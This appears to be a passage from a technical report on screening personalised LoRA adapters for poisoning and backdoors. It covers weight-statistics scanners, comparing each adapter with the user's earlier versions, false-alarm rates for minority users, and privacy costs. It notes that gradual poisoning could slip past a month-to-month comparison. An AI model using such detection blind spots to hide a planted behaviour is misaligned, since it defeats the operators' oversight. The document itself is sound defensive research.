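Protect AI flags any code that a model file could run, whatever its apparent purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent, while JFrog extracts the code and tries to work out what it does. An adapter's weights can't be decompiled like code, so an operator has no equally direct way to clear a false alarm.

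A few scanners inspect weights. A package on PyPI, the Python package index, looks for outliers using Z-scores, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* documents a weight-distribution check that users can switch off. Layerfault, another scanner maker, publishes a small synthetic adapter with abnormal rank and weights for testing its rules. According to *lora-anomaly-suite*, the rules for unusual rank and weights should flag it, while those for unusually large norms and concentrated spectra are still candidates. A matching clean adapter, described in *lora clean control*, should trigger none of the rank, weight or norm rules. These two adapters can show whether the rules work as intended, but not how often they would flag real users' adapters.

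Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research on the properties of backdoored language models as groundwork for a practical scanner.

### What an operator has that a hub lacks

The operator of a personal service knows far more about its adapters than a hub's operator knows about the ones it hosts. The advantages below are inferences from how such a service would work, and no published study has measured them.

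The operator can use the same base model, rank and training recipe for everyone. One cut-off could then serve the whole fleet, apart from adjustments for the amount of data each user has. It can also start every adapter from the same random values, which matters more than it may seem. Training begins with B at zero and A at random values A₀. If G is the gradient, the direction in which the full weight matrix would have to move to raise the training error fastest, one step of plain gradient descent with step size η gives

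ΔW = −η G A₀ᵀA₀

leaving out the scaling factor. The product A₀ᵀA₀ removes every part of G that lies outside the few input directions that A₀ happens to contain. Two users with identical data but different starting values would therefore get different weight differences from the first step, and with the same starting values this source of difference disappears.

On Lelle's 7B model, scores for adapters with the same seed varied by at most 0.27 × 10⁻⁵ across all levels of poisoning, while scores for adapters with different seeds differed by up to 0.64 × 10⁻⁵ at the same level. Giving all adapters the same starting values should remove at least part of that noise, but probably not enough to make this statistic usable.

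The operator also has each user's earlier adapters. It can subtract last month's weight difference from this month's without building either large matrix:

ΔW_new − ΔW_old = [B_new  −B_old] · [A_new above A_old]

leaving out the scaling factor again. The result has rank 32 at most if both adapters have rank 16, so the usual shortcut still gives its singular values. Pitzalis and colleagues use the same stacking trick to add query and value changes together. A long-standing sign-off should appear in both versions and largely cancel, while a batch of poisoned messages that arrived last week would affect only the new one. If the difference looks alarming, the operator can go back to the old adapter at once and examine only the new data.

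This comparison would be weakest at detecting gradual change. An adapter that became slightly less safe each month might never show a suspicious jump, so the operator would also need to compare it with much older versions. New users have no earlier version to compare.

An operator with a million adapters can estimate a screen's false positive rate without labelling tens of thousands of them. If unsafe adapters are rare, that rate is close to the share of the fleet that the screen flags. The operator can also choose the cut-off to suit its budget, for example by investigating the adapters with the 1,000 highest scores. But to estimate how many unsafe adapters the screen misses, it would have to plant some of its own and count how many the screen catches.

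A large comparison group could also mislead. If ordinary training had weakened refusals in most adapters, weakened refusals would be typical, and the adapters that looked unusual might be the ones that left refusals intact.

### Who would get the false alarms

Users' data vary far more than the datasets in any published test. Some people write in two languages, dictate their messages, or use an assistant mainly for poetry or legal contracts. Their adapters may look unusual for reasons unrelated to safety, and a screen that compares each adapter with the others would tend to flag them.

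An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority of users. Suppose that 2 percent of a million users write mainly in a language that is rare in the fleet, and that the screen wrongly flags 30 percent of them, or 6,000 people. If the overall false positive rate is 1 percent, this group receives 60 percent of the false alarms, and the screen flags only about 0.4 percent of everyone else. The screen would probably flag the same 6,000 people again after each retraining, because their language hasn't changed.

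An operator could compare each adapter with those of users who have similar languages and amounts of data. But smaller groups give less reliable cut-offs, and grouping users by language or occupation requires the operator to infer those traits. The operator should at least measure false alarms separately for different kinds of users, using volunteers if necessary, and avoid withdrawing an adapter based on a weight score alone.

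### Reading an adapter means reading its user

Unlike a public adapter, which usually contains what its maker chose to share, a personal adapter is trained on someone's private messages, so a method that can reveal its training data can also expose details of the user's life. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could read a planted word from the strongest singular direction of heavily poisoned adapters. The same technique might reveal the name of a user's employer or medicine if that word dominated the training data. The methods most useful for explaining an alarm, such as describing adapters and steering, are also the most intrusive.

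Because precision is low, an operator that read the content of all 10,089 flagged adapters would look into the private data of 111 people with harmless adapters for each unsafe adapter it found. Waiting to read the content until after the behavioural test would reduce this to about 100 such people in total, or slightly more than one for each unsafe adapter.

Spectral statistics reveal much less about users, which is an advantage of a weight-only screen. They aren't completely anonymous, since singular values can show roughly how much data an adapter was trained on, and statistics stored monthly would record how each person's use changed. Classifiers that read singular vectors are a larger privacy concern. Africa and colleagues trained one to recognise the subject of image adapters. An operator with suitable labels could try the same method to predict a user's religion or health, and having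 the screen would make that easier even if it was built for another purpose.

How much new exposure screening creates depends on where training takes place. An operator that trains adapters on its own servers already holds the messages, although users who agreed to personalisation may not have agreed to inspection. If the adapter is trained on a phone and stays there, screening it centrally would require the operator to collect something it had promised not to collect. The phone could instead calculate the statistics itself and, if an adapter scored too high, use the base model without reporting the result. The operator would then learn nothing about the user, but it could not compare the adapter with those of other users or find out whether the alarm was right.
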